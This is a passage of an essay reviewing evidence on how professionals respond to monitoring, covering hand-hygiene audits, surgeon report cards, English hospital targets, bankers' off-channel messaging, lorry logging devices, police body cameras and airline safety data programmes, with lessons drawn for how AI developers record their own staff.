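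*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley, Furness and colleagues, 2014) measured how much an auditor's presence changes hand hygiene. For eight months, an electronic system on two organ transplant wards logged every press of a dispenser lever. The hospital's auditors wore tags, so the researchers could tell which dispensers were within sight of an auditor at any moment. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew what the study was about.

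| Dispensers | Presses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| Within sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| In another area at the same time | 1.48 |
| In the same area, one to three weeks earlier | 1.07 |
| In the same area, one to five minutes before the auditor came | 1.50 |

Each comparison addresses a different innocent explanation for the gap. The rate was still only 1.50 a few minutes before the auditors arrived, so the gap did not arise because they came at busy times, chose busy parts of the ward, or walked towards places where people were already cleaning their hands. Srigley and colleagues concluded that the result "calls into question" the compliance rates that hospitals publish.

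A threefold rise in presses may overstate the rise in compliance, because people under observation may also clean their hands when there is no need. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried to estimate compliance itself in a German intensive care unit. A trained student openly watched the staff on ten mornings and found that they cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that required it. Wi-Fi-connected dispensers recorded less use in the same rooms on other mornings, and the researchers used the difference to estimate unobserved compliance at about 53%. However, the averages they report, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without, would suggest a figure nearer 47%.

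Dispenser use returned to its old level as soon as the student left. Rahe and colleagues report that a hygiene specialist well known to the staff had recorded compliance of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years, so a more senior observer seems to prompt higher compliance. The study covers one unit for six weeks, but earlier work also found a short-lived effect. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found about 2.5 times as many dispenser uses in the room nearest the auditor, and no effect beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

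No single number can correct published rates, however. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies, in which estimates of the effect ranged from −6.9% to 65.3% and differed even between wards of the same hospital.

The staff in these studies knew what to do, because they did it whenever they were being watched. More training would therefore do little to close the gap between their observed and unobserved practice. Similarly, an evaluator who made an announced visit to an AI lab and sat in on a week of code reviews would learn how carefully staff can review each other's changes, but little about how carefully they do it in the week before a deadline.

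### Electronic monitoring that stays on the ward

Electronic monitoring can continue after a human observer leaves, so its effect might last longer. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues studied radio badges that recorded each time a staff member used a hand-hygiene dispenser. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals wore the badges, and the researchers followed some of them for three and a half years.

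The same article reports that daily dispenser use rose from about 28 presses per bed just before tracking started to 46 when it began, while use by staff without badges did not change. Use kept rising until the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month, still well above the level before tracking. The researchers estimated that at that rate of decline the gain would take ten years to disappear.

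So the observation effect lasted much longer than it does with a human auditor, though managers could not, in the researchers' phrase, "monitor and forget". Units that had complied better before the badges arrived also gained more from them, the reverse of the pattern in the feedback trials. Perhaps their managers followed up on what the badges recorded. The technology does not work everywhere. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system*, by Levin, Razon and colleagues, describes an intensive care unit that gave staff electronic bracelets and eventually scrapped the system as a failure.

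A more troubling result came from several hospital units that stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser presses. Staats and colleagues found that dispenser use in these units fell below its level before anyone wore a badge.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that fear of a penalty may have replaced the staff's own reasons for cleaning their hands, leaving them little reason to do so once the fear was gone. Economists call this crowding out. On this account, monitoring raised the chance of being caught but weakened the staff's moral reluctance to break the rule, and that reluctance did not recover when the monitoring ended.

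Dai said the team had no data on what the staff were thinking, and other explanations are possible. The hospitals did not choose at random which units would lose the tracking, so hygiene in those units may already have been slipping. Staff may also have taken the removal as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene. That would fit the Upwork trial, in which productivity fell when managers let strong performers switch off monitoring without saying why.

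Whichever explanation is right, an employer that starts tracking individuals on something they mostly do well unprompted, then drops the system because of cost or complaints, may end up worse off than if it had never started. An AI developer could reduce this risk by deciding at the outset whether it will keep a log for years, and by explaining why if it stops.

### Surgeon report cards

The stakes in most of these studies were low. They were much higher for heart surgeons in New York State, which began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery in December 1990. From 1992 it also published a rate for each surgeon, and Pennsylvania did the same late that year. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases would not look bad.

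The adjustment can use only what is in the data, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. Suppose she operates on 100 people a year, 80 with a low risk of dying (1%) and 20 with a high risk (6%). She should expect two deaths (0.8 + 1.2). If she turns away ten of the high-risk patients and takes ten more at low risk, she should expect 1.5 deaths (0.9 + 0.6). Her expected death rate falls by a quarter, although she operates no better. She keeps that gain after adjustment to the extent that the state's data miss the difference between the two groups.

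She also has reason to be cautious even if the adjustment is right on average. With only 100 patients, one unlucky death raises her mortality rate from 2% to 3%, and publishing one bad year's results could ruin her career.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons had reacted in this way. They used insurance records for elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so studying only bypass patients would have been misleading. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, since a published death rate for surgery should not affect who has one.

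Hospital spending on each patient in the previous year served as the measure of how ill they already were. After the report cards appeared, patients who had bypass surgery in the two states with report cards were about 4% to 5% healthier by this measure, relative to other states, but heart attack patients were not. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, and all of the extra operations went to the healthier ones.

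The sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about half a point. Deaths among them rose significantly under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not under another. Healthier patients had more surgery but no measurable benefit from it.

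Earlier researchers had reported dramatic improvements among New York's surgical patients. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result when they analysed only the people who had surgery, finding that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who saw only the report cards would have concluded that care was improving, even though outcomes for heart attack patients as a whole were getting worse.

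Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. In the same survey, 59% of the cardiologists who refer patients to them said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

The report cards did some good, because severely ill patients became more likely to end up at teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The data cover at most the first four years, which is too short for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for others to improve much. Dranove and colleagues did not conclude that all report cards are harmful. They suggested reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because hospitals have less control over who has a heart attack than over who has surgery. If an AI developer counts safety problems only in the projects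 its staff submit for review, staff could similarly improve the figure by not submitting the risky ones.

### Hospital targets in England

In 2001, England's Department of Health began giving each public health care organisation, known as a trust, an annual rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few "key targets" mattered most. The department published the results, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this system "targets and terror" and collected the evidence on its effects in *What's measured is what matters* (2006).

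One key target required ambulances to reach 75% of "category A" calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies) within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996 without much effect, and as late as 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts managed only 40%. Once it counted towards trusts' star ratings, the figures jumped, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Trusts could raise their figures without getting to patients any faster. The rule did not clearly define when the clock started, and some trusts classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as category A (life-threatening), while others classed more than half that way. There were strong allegations that some trusts moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes, and left rural patients to wait longer. Sometimes a patient in urgent need waited behind a less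 serious case that was in category A.

Staff in a third of ambulance trusts also "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. If times are recorded honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually between six and nine minutes. Inspectors found that some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and hardly any calls just after it.

Hospitals responded similarly to a target that patients spend no more than four hours in the emergency department. Some kept patients in ambulances outside, where the clock had not started, until they were sure of meeting the target. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. A separate rule required emergency patients to be in a bed within twelve hours, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

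The worst documented harm was in an eye department, where the hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

The system also brought gains that gaming cannot easily explain. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of waiting patients, respectively, had waited that long. Official auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors in 19, but deliberate misreporting in only three. If those trusts were typical, outright falsification accounts for little of the difference.

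Patients' accounts are even more useful, because hospital managers could not edit them. In 2002–03, 69% of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Two years later, 77% said so, while the official figure was 96%. The official figure was badly inflated, but patients still reported a real improvement of about eight points.

Bevan and Hood were more guarded, because nobody had systematically audited the data behind the ratings. They could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much the care that no one measured had suffered. They called this lack of auditing the "audit hole", and noted that ministers had little reason to fix it because they shared the credit for the reported success. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, in a passage that LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the approach worked on waiting times. Both views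 can be right, because waiting times did fall and the targets did damage care elsewhere.

### When clinicians use feedback and when they game it

A family doctor who learns privately that she prescribes too many antibiotics gains nothing by falsifying the figure. If the figure is published, she has a reason to falsify it, because patients, employers and newspapers may act on it. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) says that only public report cards improve quality and lead surgeons to select patients. But the feedback trials show that clinicians improve modestly even without a public audience. Publishing the results seems to strengthen clinicians' motives both to improve their care and to make their results look better.

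The consequences of a bad result matter at least as much. The emergency departments that left patients waiting outside in ambulances did so because their managers' jobs were under threat. Bevan and Hood think that most such gaming comes from people who broadly share the system's aims and would otherwise report honestly. These people see a neighbouring trust earn its stars by adjusting the figures, learn that honest reporting puts them at a disadvantage, and do the same. Gaming is therefore partly a result of the penalties, and an organisation cannot prevent it just by hiring people who believe in its mission.

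Clinicians also have to believe that the measure is fair. A surgeon who knows that the risk adjustment misses what makes an operation dangerous will probably feel less guilty about avoiding dangerous operations. Doctors in England had similar grounds for doubt, because one study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. Clinicians are unlikely to change their habits because of figures that the auditors themselves don't trust. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describes auditors who doubted their own figures even for hand hygiene, where the rule is simple, because staff behaved better when they noticed the auditors.

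Believing in a measure isn't enough to make clinicians comply with it, though. Few nurses dispute that clean hands protect patients, yet many still don't clean theirs when no one is watching. No experiment has separately varied a measure's audience, consequences and validity. American report cards and English star ratings raised publicity and stakes together, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to the harms or the benefits.

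Hospitals now hold many other records of their staff's conduct, from logs of who opened a patient's file to video of operations, and they can switch any of these from private feedback to public scoring. An AI developer can do the same with its own records. If it tells researchers how their risk checks compare with those of their best colleagues, the evidence suggests a small but real improvement. If it later uses the same figure to decide bonuses, it should expect a larger improvement but be less confident that the improvement is real.

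Bevan and Hood proposed several ways to make scoring harder to game. Inspectors could keep some uncertainty about what they will check and when, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. An independent body could audit the data. They also wanted inspectors to visit in person, citing the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who observed that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia nearly always get a useful tip-off from staff during a visit.

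## How do professionals get round a record they cannot refuse?

The English ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times left a false record. Bankers, lorry drivers and police officers in the United States have more often left an incomplete one. They have no right to refuse recording, but they can still influence what the record covers by using a different phone, driving faster, or leaving a camera off.

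### Bankers and their private phones

Since the 1930s, American law has required broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep records of their business, including much of what their staff write. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, uses these records when it investigates misconduct. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces a similar duty for futures and related contracts. A bank can comply fairly easily for email and chat on its own systems by storing every message automatically, but it normally has no copy of messages bankers send from their own phones.

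A long crackdown began with a case against J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had kept none of those messages. Employees throughout the firm did this and did not hide it from one another, including senior staff up to the rank of managing director, whose job was to make sure others followed the firm's rules.

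Arnston (2022) recounts in *The J.P. Morgan Scandal and What It Means for the Future* that staff at both regulators discovered the private messaging. During those years the SEC sent the firm subpoenas and document requests in numerous investigations, and the firm often responded without searching its employees' own devices. As a result, the SEC received some evidence late and some not at all. But a private message also leaves a copy on the other person's phone, so someone else may find it even if the bank doesn't look.

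J.P. Morgan paid the SEC $125 million, and its settlement with the CFTC brought the total to $200 million (Shearman & Sterling, *SEC And CFTC Bring $200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution*). The SEC then opened investigations into other firms and invited them to report themselves. In August 2023 it fined 11 firms $289 million, and the CFTC's fines raised the total to $549 million, according to Legal Dive. By then the SEC alone had brought 30 cases, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024).

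A year later the SEC settled with 26 more firms on a single day. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* quotes the SEC as saying that the failures again involved people "at multiple levels of authority, including supervisors and senior managers". The fines ranged from $400,000 to $50 million. Three firms that had reported themselves paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements* describes as a significant reduction.

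The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions in total since fiscal year 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties, not including the CFTC's share. In the same release, issued in April 2026 under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC said these cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had wasted its resources. FTI Consulting's *SEC FY 2025 Results* notes that none of the actions filed under Atkins were of this kind.

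The duty to keep records remains, though Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists possible changes to it among the SEC's plans. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the SEC has also lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years. Bankers who use WhatsApp for work probably face less risk of SEC enforcement now than they did in 2023.

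It is hard to know how much harm the missing messages did. In 2021 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, pointed out that traders had used unofficial channels in the 2013 foreign exchange scandal. The SEC under later leadership is right that a case about missing records doesn't show that anyone lost money, but losses would be hard to show in such a case because the evidence would be in the messages that nobody kept. Most of those messages were probably ordinary business, sent by WhatsApp because a client or a boss liked it.

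Senior people's involvement matters more than the totals. A junior banker whose managing director texts her about a deal can hardly insist on moving to email, and she learns that the written policy isn't the one people follow. An AI developer that wants to know whether staff will keep sensitive discussions on its recorded systems should therefore look first at where its executives hold theirs.

### When moving off the record pays

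Under the deterrence condition, people keep a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. This assumes that misconduct has a single probability of detection, but someone with a second channel can choose between two probabilities.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A researcher is thinking of passing confidential results to a friend at a rival company. Doing so is worth 100 to her, and getting caught would cost her 400. If she uses the company's logged chat, the chance that the company catches her is 50%. On her own phone it is 5%, but switching costs her 30 in inconvenience and awkward explanations. Her expected gains are:

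- on the logged chat, 100 − (0.50 × 400) = −100;
- on her own phone, 100 − (0.05 × 400) − 30 = 50.

Logging deters her from using the chat, but she still makes a net gain of 50 by switching. Anyone who judged the log by how much misconduct it recorded would think it had completely succeeded.

The table changes the figures a few at a time.

| Change | Expected gain from switching |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
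| Detection on the logged chat rises from 50% to 90% | 50 |
| Detection on private phones rises from 5% to 20% | −10 |
| The cost of switching rises from 30 to 90 | −10 |
| The penalty rises from 400 to 1,500 | −5 |
| Her whole team already uses private phones, so switching costs nothing and detection falls to 1% | 96 |

Better detection on the chat makes no difference, because she has already left it. To stop her, the company would have to raise detection on private phones above 17.5%, the cost of switching above 80, or the penalty above 1,400. None of these is easy. Few employees would let the company search their phones, and a very large penalty is hard to impose on a respected colleague.

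Logging still prevents some misconduct. Suppose the chance of detection on the chat was also 5% before the company began logging it. Anyone with more than 20 to gain would then have broken the rule there. Once the chat is logged, only people with more than 50 to gain find it worth switching to a phone. Logging therefore stops misconduct worth between 20 and 50, but misconduct worth more moves to the phone. That is a problem if the most profitable misconduct is also the most harmful.

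A company can also punish staff for moving work conversations to private phones, whatever the messages contain. If it caught one in five of them and imposed a penalty worth 300 to them, the expected penalty of 60 would outweigh the researcher's gain of 50. American regulators did something like this when they fined firms for missing messages without having to prove that the messages hid a crime. But those fines fell on firms. They affect a banker only if her firm passes some of the cost on to her, and a managing director who texts clients himself is in a poor position to do that.

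Honest people may also switch to private channels because it is easier. A banker might do so if her client answers WhatsApp at once but email the next day. The cheapest remedy may be to make the recorded channel as convenient as the private one. That would bring back most of the honest traffic, and the remaining private messages would be more suspicious.

### Lorry drivers and the clock

Federal rules have limited the working hours of American lorry drivers since the 1930s, because tired drivers crash. Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that drivers, their employers and their customers have got round the limits for about as long, when the limits stood in the way of making money. Paper logbooks were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all long-distance lorries have had to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and is hard to manipulate. The limits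 on hours did not change, but the Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021), Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested whether this happened. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest haulage companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule changed little for them, and eight of these served as the comparison group. If small companies changed after December 2017 and the eight did not, the rule was the likely cause.

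Drivers kept to their hours more often after electronic logging became mandatory. Companies with a single lorry had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate took effect and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. Small companies still broke the limits more often than large ones.

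But the same single-lorry companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Crashes among small companies did not fall relative to the large ones, and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reports increases of 11.6% for independent owner-drivers and 9% for companies with two to 20 lorries. Scott and colleagues' published abstract is more cautious, which seems right.

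The raw national crash totals don't help. The Truckers Report's *Whoops, ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents, Unsafe Driving Behavior, Says Report* gives 1,717 crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 during the three months of light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards. Light enforcement began in mid-December, so winter roads could explain much of the increase.

Many drivers earn more by covering more miles, so a limit on hours that they cannot evade gives them a reason to drive faster. Suppose a delivery is 600 miles away, which takes 12 hours at an average of 50 miles an hour, and the limit is 11 hours at the wheel. With a paper log, the driver could drive for 12 hours and write down 11. With the device, he can arrive late, refuse the job, or raise his average speed to about 55. To average 55 on a route with towns and traffic, he may have to go a good deal faster on the open road.

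Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for swapping one kind of offence for another. Unlike the bankers, who continued the same conversations where nobody kept a copy, the drivers did stop working some of their illegal hours. But the pressure to work those hours hadn't eased, and the device recorded how long they drove, not how well. The swap may have made the roads less safe, because research has tied fatal lorry crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

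This evidence is strong for the change in violations but weaker for its consequences. It depends on the eight large companies being a fair guide to what would have happened at small ones, and it covers less than nine months after the mandate, so drivers and customers may later have settled on more realistic schedules. Still, an AI developer could easily repeat the mistake by logging whether researchers have run the required safety tests before a launch but not changing the launch date. The researchers may then run every test but read the results in a hurry.

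### Who controls the switch on a police camera?

A police officer with a body camera usually has to turn it on. Many police forces bought the cameras hoping officers would use less force if they knew they were on film. The Council on Criminal Justice describes the research on this as a mix of positive, negative and null findings.

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) offers one explanation for the mix. The researchers had run ten trials with 2,122 patrol officers in eight police departments, randomly assigning shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter from the moment they left the car and to tell people they were recording. Averaged over the ten trials, the cameras had no effect on the use of force. The researchers then divided the trials by how far officers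 had followed these instructions.

| What officers did | Trials | Use of force on camera shifts compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as instructed | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, and left cameras off on other shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on all shifts | 4 | No difference |

Ariel and colleagues planned this analysis in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But nobody assigned discretion at random, so departments that made their officers follow the instructions may have been better run in other ways. Two of the three trials in the strict group had only 22 and 23 front-line officers. The data on force also came from officers' own reports, and an officer who knows that a video exists has more reason to report using force.

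It is unclear why force rose in the second group. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers turned the cameras on when an encounter was already becoming violent, and that doing so in the middle of an argument may have made people angrier. That anger could explain the rise, but the late start alone can't, because the study compared whole shifts, and filming only the worst moments doesn't add force to a shift.

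The largest trial is evidence against the idea that an always-on camera restrains its wearer. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so chance could easily have produced the difference. They also found no significant effect on complaints from the public.

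The reason doesn't seem to be that officers left their cameras off. The department required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call. On 98% of days in 2016, it had at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended, and on the remaining days officers still made about 96% of the expected videos. Washington's officers clearly weren't avoiding the cameras on a large scale, though a count of videos can't show whether an officer started recording late or stopped early.

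Yokum and colleagues considered several other explanations. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras, or passers-by with phones may already have been filming everything that mattered. Officers with and without cameras also attended about a third of calls together, which could have hidden a difference between the two groups. But the researchers found no effect at night, when fewer passers-by are filming, and no general change across the department after the cameras arrived.

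Taken together, the trials support limiting officers' choice of when to record, even if that wouldn't reduce violence, because an officer who controls the camera's switch also controls which encounters anyone can review later. Whether a complete record changes conduct probably depends on how it is used. In the restaurants that cut theft, managers received a weekly report with a server's name on it, whereas police video that nobody watches adds little to an officer's chance of getting into trouble.

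At AI developers, too, someone decides whether a researcher can open an unlogged session with an internal model, which executives' channels the company archives, and who can turn the logging system off for maintenance. If the people whose conduct is in question make these decisions case by case, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a gap in the log. Automatic logging from the start of a session removes most of the choice. If someone needs to turn it off, the system can record who did so and notify a person outside the team.

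Some gaps are legitimate. Even in the strict police trials, officers could switch off their cameras for cases such as serious sexual violence and for conversations with informants. These exceptions were tolerable because the police had agreed on them in advance, by type of case, so an officer in a tense encounter could not invent one. A developer could agree on similar exceptions in advance for medical matters, legal advice and reports of wrongdoing.

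### How avoidance and surveillance feed each other

Managers who discover that staff are avoiding a record usually want to record more. In *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, Anteby and Chan (2018) studied what can happen next among officers of the federal Transportation Security Administration (TSA) who screen passengers and bags at a large American airport. The researchers interviewed 89 employees and managers.

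The TSA received more than 7,000 complaints in 2009 alone about belongings that vanished during screening, and it responded by installing cameras, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*. Boston College's *Curtis Chan* adds that managers thought airline staff were more likely to be the thieves but put cameras over the screeners anyway. The screeners came to believe that managers also used the footage to look for trivial faults, such as reading a newspaper or checking a phone.

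Many screeners told the researchers that they felt constantly seen but rarely noticed. They expected the cameras to catch their mistakes, but did not expect anyone to look at the footage and see them helping a frightened passenger. So they tried to stay out of sight by taking longer breaks and extra trips to the bathroom, going for walks, and avoiding conversations with supervisors. Managers took this behaviour as a reason for more surveillance, which gave the screeners more reason to hide.

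The screeners were avoiding an unpleasant feeling, not stealing or doing anything close to it. But to a manager, an employee who keeps disappearing looks like one with something to hide. Both sides could behave quite reasonably and still make matters steadily worse.

The study is limited to interviews at one workplace. It shows how people on both sides explained their actions, but not how much of the extra surveillance came from the cycle and how much from cheap cameras or managerial habit. Surveillance can also spread when nobody is avoiding it. The LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how the government required a device in trucking to count hours, and companies then built much broader monitoring of their own on it.

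Even so, the cycle is easy to imagine at an AI developer. The company announces that it will search its chat archive for leakers. Staff who have never leaked anything start to discuss delicate subjects by phone, because they don't want a stranger to read a careless joke. The security team notices that certain channels have gone quiet, concludes that people are hiding something, and asks for software on everyone's laptop. Chan advises managers to ask at the outset what the surveillance is for and whether it is achieving that. The security team would have to admit that the search was meant to find leakers and had so far mainly detected staff moving their conversations elsewhere.

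The cycle also helps the few who do have something to hide. When almost everyone uses the recorded channel, a researcher who insists on using her own phone stands out, and a colleague may ask why. Once the whole team has moved to private phones, she can use hers without needing an excuse or attracting attention. In the last row of the table of illustrative figures, her colleagues' move nearly doubles her expected gain from switching, from 50 to 96.

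## When do professionals accept being recorded?

Airline pilots are recorded in far more detail than the airport screeners who tried to stay off camera, yet their largest union supports the recording. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots at American and Canadian airlines, wrote to the US government in favour of renewing the related data collection. Pilots agreed to be recorded on terms that limit who can learn their names and what can happen to them. Hospitals that record operations have offered surgeons and nurses similar terms, with less success so far. These terms protect people who make honest mistakes, but several would also make it harder to catch a thief.

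### How flight data monitoring works

Airliners carry a flight data recorder built to survive a crash, so that investigators can work out what happened. Flight data monitoring uses the same kind of data from ordinary flights to find problems before anyone crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a trial with interested airlines in 1995, and the FAA still describes the programme as voluntary. The usual procedure, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), runs like this:

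1. Sensors measure such things as speed, rate of descent and bank angle, and a recorder on the aircraft stores the results. Some recorders hold more than 2,000 kinds of measurement.
2. Airline staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft sends it over a wireless link.
3. Software hides anything that could identify the crew and looks for moments when the aircraft went outside the airline's limits, for instance by banking more than 45 degrees.
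4. A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives checks whether each event was real. An aircraft that seems to stray from its approach path may only have been switching to a parallel runway.
5. If the team needs to know why something happened, one member, the gatekeeper, can look up the crew for a limited time. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain whom the pilots' union has chosen.
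6. The airline changes its training or procedures if necessary, and sends the FAA summary statistics, generally without its own name on them.

Nobody can contact a pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper is normally the one who calls. Suppose a captain banks to 62 degrees, steep enough that the team may want an explanation. The rest of the team knows that some crew did this, but only the gatekeeper can find out which one. The captain then explains himself to the gatekeeper, who is also a pilot, and not to his manager.

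Airlines can do without pilots' names because they learn more from patterns across flights. The FAA found that summaries of many flights were more useful than detailed data from one flight for tracing the causes of systemic problems. If crews on every type of aircraft descend too steeply at one airport, the problem is probably the approach rather than the captains. The record is also less personal than it sounds, since it covers what the aircraft did and not what the pilots said to each other.

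### What the government promised

The FAA's rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part unless the FAA put such protection into its regulations.

The FAA's first proposal, in 2000, was narrower. It ruled out using the data to punish anyone but allowed what the agency called "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA gave way. Airlines and pilots' unions were on the same side, and had even filed a joint comment, because the FAA could take action against either of them.

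The rule binds the FAA but not the airline, so a pilot's protection from her employer depends on what her union has negotiated. The rule also covers only the data. The FAA said it would send inspectors wherever the summary figures suggested a problem, and it could still penalise what those inspectors saw. An airline that fails to correct a danger its data reveal can lose the FAA's approval, which would leave any data it collects afterwards unprotected.

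### Reporting one's own mistakes

Flight data can show that an aircraft descended too fast, but not that a confusing instruction distracted the captain. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects such explanations by encouraging employees to report safety problems, including their own errors. American Airlines started the first programme in 1994. By the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 at more than 70 companies, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

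Under the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), each report goes to a committee of a company manager, an employees' representative and an FAA inspector. They decide by consensus, meaning each can live with the result, but if they cannot agree on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation, the inspector decides alone. The FAA takes no action against a person whose report is accepted. The committee may ask her to retrain or see a mentor, but her personnel file should not mention it.

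The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, and any that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The guidance defines recklessness as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". If a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA may use all of it as evidence. If the committee excludes a report for another reason, such as recklessness, the FAA can use only basic facts like the date and flight number to start its own investigation.

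In a just culture, people are not punished for honest mistakes, such as mishearing an altitude, but can be punished for recklessness or deliberate rule-breaking. Earlier FAA guidance gave two examples of "intentional disregard for safety", including a first officer who reported that he had inspected the aircraft when he had never checked the top of the wing for ice. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) criticised the guidance for not defining the term.

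A just culture produces reports only if employees believe that reporting is unlikely to get them punished. Suppose a pilot has flown at the wrong altitude, and punishment would cost her $20,000. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the airline will find out if she keeps quiet, so silence has an expected cost of $1,000. Reporting means retraining, which she would pay $400 to avoid, and some chance that the airline punishes her anyway. She will report if she puts that chance at 1%, which makes the expected cost of reporting $600, but not if she puts it at 4%, which makes it $1,200.

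These figures are invented, and many pilots would report for the sake of safety even if they lost something by it. But the figures suggest that a few cases of discipline, or just rumours of them, could stop people who have done nothing reckless from reporting.

### Why four airlines' programmes lapsed

The guidance leaves one large gap in the protection. An airline may not base discipline on an accepted report, but it may still discipline the pilot using evidence from another source. AeroSafety World and the Office of Inspector General describe how disputes over airlines' treatment of pilots who had reported halted four programmes between 2006 and 2009.

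| Airline | When the pilots' programme ended | What the dispute was about | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | December 2006 | Test flights and interviews for pilots who had reported | January 2009 |
| American | Late 2008 | Discipline based on the airline's own evidence | March 2009 |
| US Airways | Late 2008 | Action against pilots who had reported | By May 2009 |
| Comair | Late 2008 | Action against pilots who had reported | No return on record by May 2009 |

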